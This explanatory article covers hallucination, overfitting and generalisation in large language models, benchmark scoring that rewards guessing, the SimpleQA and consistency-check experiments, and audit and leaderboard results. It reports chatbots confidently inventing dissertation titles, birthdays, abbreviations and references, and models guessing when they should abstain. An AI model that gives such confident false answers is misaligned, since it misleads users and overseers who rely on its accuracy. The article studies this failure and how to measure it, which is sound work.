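# Hallucination, Overfitting and Poor Generalisation in Large Language Models, and the Case for Auditing Them

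## How language models are trained, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do tools that draft legal briefs, summarise medical visits and write software. Their output is usually fluent but not always true, and the false parts read as smoothly as the rest.

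Researchers use three terms for the main failures. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the model's source material. Overfitting is when a model fits its training data, or a particular test, so closely that it performs worse on new cases of the same kind. Poor generalisation is weak performance on cases outside the training data, and it often gets worse when those cases also differ in kind from the training examples. One proposed remedy is an audit, a systematic and independent examination of a system, reported to the people who rely on it. How much auditing these systems need depends on how the failures arise and how common they are.

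### From text to chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "unbelievable", for example, might become three tokens: "un", "believ" and "able". Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the run, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

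$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model itself produced. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model text and adjust its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it and developers can use enormous corpora. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on their use in fundamental physics, puts the typical size at between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion tokens. This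 stage produces a base model.

The penalty measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text, not whether they are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A base model trained on thousands of biographies will complete "She was born on" with a date because a date comes next in such sentences. That date may be wrong, and for an obscure person the training text may not contain the information needed to determine the right one.

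Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on either human preferences or an objective check, such as whether a sum is correct. Human preferences are a weaker guide to truth than objective checks, because raters can prefer a confident wrong answer that they cannot verify.

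People use language models through larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval can supply facts that were missing from the training data or have changed since it was collected, but the passage may be wrong, or the model may write something the passage doesn't support. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular system at a particular date, and a rate measured without web search is a poor guide to how the same model performs with it.

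Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right.

### Hallucination: false, or merely unsupported

In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three dates, also all wrong.

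Those answers were false about the world. A statement can also be inconsistent with a document that the user supplied, and either kind of failure can occur without the other. Suppose a memo gives the date of a meeting as 3 May, but the meeting is on 5 May. A summary that gives 3 May is faithful to the memo but false, while one that gives 5 May is true but unfaithful, since nothing in the memo supports it. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence to real-world knowledge.

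Checking whether a text is faithful to its source takes different evidence from checking whether it is factually correct. Someone who compares an AI-written medical note with a recording of the visit is testing faithfulness and needs only those two things. A judge who looks up whether a cited case exists is testing factual accuracy and has to consult sources outside the document.

Researchers also classify hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they do not define these terms in quite the same way. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader cannot verify against it. The paper on paraphrasing and translation instead calls a hallucination intrinsic if a checker can detect it from the system's input and output alone, and extrinsic if the checker needs other information.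 An invented detail in a summary is extrinsic under the survey's definition but intrinsic under the paper's, because a checker can see that it is missing from the source. Counts of "extrinsic" hallucinations from different studies may therefore cover different sentences.

### Overfitting, memorisation and distribution shift

Suppose developers train a small model on a thousand sums of two-digit numbers, and it adds 37 and 48 correctly because that sum was among them. If it then fails on 36 + 49, which was not in the training data, it has overfitted. If it gets new two-digit sums right but fails on seven-digit ones, it fails because the new cases differ in kind from those it was trained on. Researchers call this change distribution shift.

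The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *3.6. Generalization*, makes overfitting precise with two quantities. Training error is the average loss of a model $f$ on its $n$ training examples. Generalisation error is the loss to expect on a new example from the same source $P$:

$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}l(x_i,y_i,f(x_i)),\qquad R=E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,l(x,y,f(x))\,]$$

Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, so developers estimate it on examples withheld from training. Overfitting appears as a gap between the error on the training examples and the error on the withheld ones. The textbook illustrates this with two students. One memorises the answers to past exams, scores 100% on recycled questions and may be unable to answer new ones. The other learns the patterns and scores 90% on both kinds. An exam made of recycled questions would wrongly rank the first student higher.

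The best models often do far better on their training data than on fresh data, so a gap between the two is not always a fault. The error on fresh data is what matters to a user. Models also have to memorise some facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, because no general pattern yields them. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of different sizes and measured how much of the training text each could complete correctly before its error on withheld text began to rise. Larger models generally memorised more before that point. A model can therefore memorise a good deal while its performance on fresh text is still improving.

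A language model can store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. It estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight). That is about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, while a trillion tokens of text take up terabytes. In the paper's experiments, models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to generalise. A model therefore cannot retain most of the details in a large corpus, which fits with models being weakest on rare facts, though the experiments did not test that directly.

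When a model does worse on a new test than on an old one, the cause could be overfitting to the old test or distribution shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed how to tell them apart. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image-recognition models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. The team split this loss into the effects of adaptation to the particular old photographs, a systematic difference between old and new photographs, and luck in sampling. With 10,000 new images, luck could account for a point or two. More accurate models tended to lose slightly less, which is evidence against overfitting, because years of tuning to the old test should have made later models lose the most. When the team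 kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. The new photographs were a little harder despite the team's efforts to match them, and that difference alone lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

That result needs to be checked before it is applied to language models. The image models were trained on one set of photographs and tested on another, but a language model's training data, when scraped from the web, can include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination.

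### What a test score conceals

Suppose a model is tested on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, 40 of which were in its training data. It answers all 40 of those correctly, along with 30 of the other 60, so it scores 70%, but its accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 50%. The score also doesn't show whether the model gave false answers to the 30 questions it missed or said it did not know. If users ask vaguer questions than those in the benchmark, or write in a language that is rare in the training data, even 50% is too high an estimate of the model's accuracy.

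A hospital or law firm deciding whether to deploy the model sees a score of 70%. The inflated score conceals the model's weak generalisation and the scoring rule conceals its hallucinations, so the buyer has no reason to check for either. Real accuracy scores can also conceal wrong answers. OpenAI compared two of its own models whose accuracy on a test of factual questions differed by two percentage points, and one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider pattern in which results before deployment do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. Among the causes it lists are contamination, outdated tests and tests that cover too narrow a set of tasks.

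### Counting errors

The same errors in a language model's output can give very different error rates depending on whether they are counted per claim, per document or per user, so a rate means very little without its unit. Suppose 50 people each ask a system for two reports, and each report makes 20 factual claims. That is 100 documents and 2,000 claims. If 20 of the claims are false, the error rate per claim is 1%. If the false claims are in 20 different documents, 20% of documents contain an error; if they are in five, 5% do. If those five documents went to five different people, 10% of users received a false claim. If only one of those users complains, a register of incidents gains a single entry, with no record of how many reports the system wrote.

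The error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. If a model declines to answer half of its questions and gets another quarter wrong, its error rate is 25% over all questions and 50% over those it answered.

Converting a rate per claim into a rate per document takes one assumption. Let each claim be false with probability $p$. It is then true with probability $1-p$. If the claims are independent, so that one being false makes no difference to the others, all $n$ of them are true with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false claim is what remains:

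$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 20 this is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The chance climbs quickly with length:

| False claims, on average | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 64% | 99% |

According to the formula, a system must get no more than about one claim in 2,000 wrong to keep the chance of any error in a 20-claim document below 1%.

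Real errors are not independent, however. At a rate of 1% per claim, a 20-claim document contains 0.2 false claims on average, regardless of how the errors are distributed. The share of documents with at least one false claim could be as low as 1%, if every such document were entirely false, or as high as 20%, if no document had more than one. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is close to that maximum. Clustering lowers the true share, but the documents that do contain errors then contain more of them.

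Errors can be expected to cluster, because a model that lacks information on a topic tends to get several claims about it wrong, and each false claim becomes input for the next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims. When questioned separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue more generally that errors matter at a small share of key tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, where the model commits to a fact or a step of logic, and that later text stays consistent with a wrong commitment. They base this on other groups' measurements and have not fitted it to a benchmark of their own. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also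 rejects the assumption that errors are independent, because a transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes one token after another through the same fixed matrices, which correlates the errors.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the clustering in long answers from small open-weight models. A claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported, and the larger models had the higher ratios. Chakrabarti checked that the effect held in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a restriction that limits but does not fully remove the influence of hard topics. The value of $p$ also changes over the course of an answer. On one test, about 11% of the claims made by a model with 32 billion parameters were unsupported at the start of its answers, compared with roughly 28% at the end.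 A reader who finds one false claim in such a document has good reason to check the ones that follow it.

### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and human review

People use the words evaluation, audit, monitoring and human review loosely, but they name different activities. An evaluation measures how a model or system performs on chosen tasks, before or after release. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and assessing evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to those with a stake in it. The paper proposes auditing the developer, the model and the products that others build on the model. Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly once it is in use. In human review, a person checks individual outputs before they take effect.

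An audit will usually draw on evaluations, but a developer's evaluation of its own model is not an audit in this sense, because it is not independent. (The looser definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes internal audits.) Monitoring matters because developers keep changing systems after release, and because users bring cases that no test contained. Only human review can stop a particular false statement from reaching a patient or a court, but reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If one claim in a hundred is false, a reviewer of 20-claim documents will find nothing wrong in at least four out of five of them, and may start to check less carefully.

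## Why models guess: the SimpleQA experiments and the theory behind them

Reviewers would have fewer false claims to look for if language models said "I don't know" whenever they lacked the information. In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none searched the web or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

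*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. The paper, published in *Nature*, grew out of a 2025 preprint from OpenAI, where three of the four authors have worked. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in the training data is true. They argue that false statements persist after post-training because the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

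### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. It shows that a well-calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also write invalid texts.

Imagine a quiz in which each item is a short text and the player has to label it valid or false. Half the items come from the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible but false texts, drawn at random with equal chances. Any language model can serve as a player without further training: look up the probability that the model gives to the text, and label the text valid if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false texts. Their main result is

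$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is false, $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it mislabels, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, is a narrow measure of miscalibration: the gap between the share of training texts above the threshold and the share of the model's own texts above it.

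The argument treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

- Above the threshold, the quiz mistakes are false texts that the model labels valid. Each false text comes up in the quiz with probability $1/(2|E|)$, because false items fill half the quiz and share it equally. The model generates that same text with a probability greater than $1/|E|$, or it would not be above the threshold. So the model produces these falsehoods at least twice as often as they cause mistakes in the quiz.
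- Below the threshold, the quiz mistakes are valid texts that the model labels false. Suppose a share $q$ of the training text lies there. Those texts cause mistakes on $q/2$ of the quiz, and twice that is $q$. The model also puts about $q$ of its own output below the threshold, give or take $\delta$. Valid texts can account for very little of this output, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be false.

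Adding the two cases gives the bound.

A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model must give the birthday of someone whose birthday it has never seen. One date is valid and the other 364 are false. With no information to favour any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date false. It is then right about all the false items in the quiz and wrong about all the valid ones, an error rate of 50%. No date lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate when it gives a date is therefore $1-1/364$, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

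A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. For example, a model that completes every text with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but its output is very unlike the training data and its $\delta$ is large. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling the probabilities of those outputs down or up would reduce the pretraining loss, and the magnitude of the loss's slope under this scaling is exactly $\delta$. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore have a $\delta$ near zero, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

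This constraint does not apply to post-training. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has stopped hallucinating to be poorly calibrated in this sense, so the theorem does not show that a finished chatbot must state falsehoods.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where the quiz is hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for such facts Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to a quantity that can in principle be counted in the training data.

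The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing nowhere else in the data. If 20% of the statements of birthdays are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, then the singleton rate is 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The link between the two numbers comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the data never gave, and the model gets those questions wrong. It may well have memorised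 the birthdays that appear once, but their share is an estimate of how much is missing.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that nothing in the training data bears on a missing birthday. It can therefore treat the true date as if someone had drawn it at random after training ended. However the model labels the dates, its expected error rate on quiz items about that person is one half. Doubling this, as the main theorem allows, turns the 20% of missing birthdays into a 20% error rate. With the correction terms, for $N$ training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

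$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{\min|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

The term $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. With a billion training examples and $\delta$ at zero, the corrections take about one percentage point off the 20%. With a million examples they take off about 12 points, which lowers the bound to about 8%. The supplement also constructs a calibrated learner that nearly matches the bound. It memorises every date it has seen. For other people, it abstains at the same rate as in the training data and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is also about 20%, so no general argument of this kind could give a much higher bound.

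Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem. The theorem already allows for these replies, and a calibrated model produces them only as often as they occur in that data.

National capitals appear in the data many times, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. However, the theorem makes the simplifying assumptions that each fact has one possible wording and is independent of every other fact. Allowing several wordings would probably raise the error rate, but a real model can sometimes infer a rare fact from related ones, which would lower it.

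### Letter counting and invented references

Some errors concern things that do follow a pattern. Chatbots have miscounted letters, wrongly stating for example that "There are 3 Ls in SPELL", although counting letters takes only a simple rule. They make this mistake because language models receive text as tokens. If "SPELL" is a single token, nothing in the input shows which letters it contains. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, one that cannot represent the concept well by design or fits it badly after training.

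Their clearest example is the trigram model, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", the last two words are the same, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common and those are the only endings, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training data would not help, but a model that takes in more words at once gets both right.

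Invented references are harder to explain. A published work tends to appear many times, on its author's web page, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Yet models have invented references often enough to make this a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, but they do not test this.

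The distinction affects which remedies can work. A developer can fix letter counting with a better design or by letting the model run a short program, but neither would supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses when asked for a thousand birthdays it has no information about will, on average, score about three points and give 997 false dates. A model that abstains gives no false dates, but it ranks lower because it scores zero.

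Most prominent tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician served as vice president. The two OpenAI models mentioned earlier, which had similar accuracy but very different numbers of wrong answers, took this test:

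| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered about twice as many questions as the newer one, and nearly all the difference went into wrong answers.

The accuracy gap could mean that o4-mini had learned slightly more, or only that it guessed more. To find out which, Kalai and colleagues ran the test again at default settings, with and without an instruction to guess when unsure. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini (their name for the newer model) got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower because it guessed less, not because it had learned less. Most of the guesses it had held back would have been wrong. The instruction almost eliminated its abstentions, raising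 its correct answers by 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

One remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school examinations do. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero when $p(1+L)>L$, so the model should answer only if

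$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

For $L=3$, the threshold $t$ is 75%. Answering with 80% confidence then earns $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average, and answering with 70% confidence earns $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy and the threshold is zero. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns none, the threshold is again 75%.

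With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini's published results give a score of $22-26=-4$ per hundred questions and o4-mini's give $24-75=-51$, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. Both scores are negative, so either model would have done better by declining every question.

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because making up the load limit of a lift does far more harm than making up the meaning of an abbreviation. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the rule for scoring errors. The same question can then appear with several penalties, and a good model should answer more often when the penalty is lower. They would add these rubrics to the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence while most headline scores still reward guessing.

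### The consistency experiment

In February 2026, the team tested a simple fix for hallucination on four leading models to see which kind of scoring would favour it. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The method assumes that a model will usually repeat an answer it has learned and vary one it makes up, as the chatbot did when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

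The team used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check, then with it. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with an unstated penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
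| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. It also removed some correct answers, so every model's accuracy fell, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

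With a stated rubric, the check raised the score at every penalty the team tried, including zero. However, the team changed the method for the zero-penalty case. The model was instructed never to abstain, so the system chose the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by only one or two points.

The check raised all four scores even when the penalty for errors was not stated in the question, so a benchmark could reverse the incentive just by subtracting points for errors. Stating the penalty also gives the model information it can use. Adding it to the question, with no other change, raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The check alone raised the score to 0.28, and the two together raised it to 0.30.

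The models used that information imperfectly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even when the question stated the penalty. They were too confident and would have done better by always abstaining.

The experiment shows what each scoring rule would reward, but not that any developer has dropped a fix because it lowered an accuracy score, and the paper gives no example. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties well and still misjudge the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose without stating a penalty. Testing for that would require questions with no stated rubric and a scoring rule that reflects the harm of each error, which is hard to agree on.

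### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several mathematical results seem to show that hallucination can never be eliminated. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. They list all the language models in some computable family and all possible questions, then define the true answer to question $i$ so that it differs from the answer each of the first $i$ models gives. Every model on the list therefore answers infinitely many questions wrongly by this definition. The earlier *Calibrated language models must hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a version of the singleton bound without prompts or abstentions.

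OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A program that holds a table of a thousand verified facts and answers "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues would still count nearly all of its answers as hallucinations, because their definition covers any output that differs from the true answer, including an admission of ignorance. Their diagonal argument therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that every model must assert falsehoods. The Kalai and Vempala result depends on calibration, which post-training can break.

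The table of facts avoids errors by abstaining on almost every question, which makes it nearly useless. A general-purpose model has to work out where its own knowledge ends, and OpenAI points out that this can be easier for a weaker model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate its confidence each time.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a mechanism for making a judgement of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affected one another. One group of features promotes declining to answer and is active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features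 suppress that default and the model answers. When the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines.

The team tested this account by artificially activating the "known" features during the question about Batkin, and the model made up an answer about him. The model failed in a similar way without any intervention when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The authors suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not recall a paper by him.

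If such errors arise this way, the model is detecting whether it recognises the name, which is only a rough proxy for whether it knows the answer. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one small model that is now two years old, so it illustrates a cause of hallucination but doesn't show how common it is. It does suggest why a model might hallucinate obscure facts about well-known people, since the name appears often in the training data but a detail such as a birthday may appear once or never.

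### What retrieval and consistency checks leave

Web search supplies many of the facts that training missed. According to OpenAI, some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 71% in the consistency experiment. But even a model with perfect search has to abstain when the answer can't be found, as with the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark launch announcement from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP" in which the letters clearly stand for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes them to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

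Consistency checks catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next but miss those a model repeats. In the SimpleQA experiment, about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave after the check were still wrong, compared with 28% before it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell only from 45% to 37%. Having the same model judge whether its answers agree can introduce further mistakes. The method also takes three calls to the model instead of one, which matters for a service with millions of users. Because consistent answers can still be wrong, the check cannot replace looking up the answer in a reliable source.

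### The latest results on AA-Omniscience

The AA-Omniscience benchmark follows the idea of penalising errors. It gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that describes it, specifies that models answer from memory, without search tools or supplied documents. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. At its launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. In October 2026 the company dropped the questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000.

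In the December 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers.

The page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

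$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Suppose a model gets 68% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70%. The rate applies only to the other 32%, so the model answers $0.32\times0.70$, or about 22%, of all questions wrongly. By the same calculation, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about 57%, although it answers only 12% of the questions wrongly.

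The rate can also rise a good deal when the number of errors hardly changes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older questions, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers therefore increased only from about 22 to about 24 per hundred questions, although the rate rose by nine points, and the two models' net scores were level.

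The lowest rate on the current list is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A rate of 4% means that at most 4% of all answers are wrong, but it doesn't measure how many are right, and a model can reach it by declining almost every question.

Developers can reduce guessing without giving up correct answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. These rates reflect how readily each model guesses on hard questions without web search, not how often it makes errors in ordinary ChatGPT use.

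Some headline scores have begun to take account of this. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and adds an option to decline. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to adapt existing tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main ranking of models gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate.

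This particular mixture is flawed because it can lower a model's score for giving another right answer. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now leaves unanswered. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which would add 0.10 points to its overall score. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and take away 0.14 points. Its overall score would fall by 0.04 points, while the benchmark's own net score would rise by a point.

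## False statements in everyday chatbot use: ChatGPT traffic and news answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of hard factual questions, which models usually answer without web search. In everyday use, people ask ChatGPT to explain a tax form or rewrite an email, and it can search the web before it answers. Two 2025 studies came closer to this kind of use. OpenAI had its models answer prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and found a major false claim in 5% to 22% of the responses, depending on the model. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged chatbots' answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The rates differ mostly because the two groups counted different things as errors and tested different models.

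### How OpenAI tests ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company trained and tested them. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI had several models with web browsing switched on answer prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. Another language model, also with web access, then checked the answers for major and minor factual errors.

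OpenAI explains the grading step by step only for a companion test, which uses public questions that ask for a biography or a detailed account of a topic. In that test, OpenAI's model o3 first lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 are then given ten claims each, along with the prompt and the full answer. They search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. The grader for ChatGPT traffic also extracts and checks claims, but the exact procedure may differ.

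OpenAI reported these results for ChatGPT traffic:

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Responses with at least one major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The fast model gpt-5-main, which handled most ChatGPT questions at the time, replaced GPT-4o. The slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, replaced o3.

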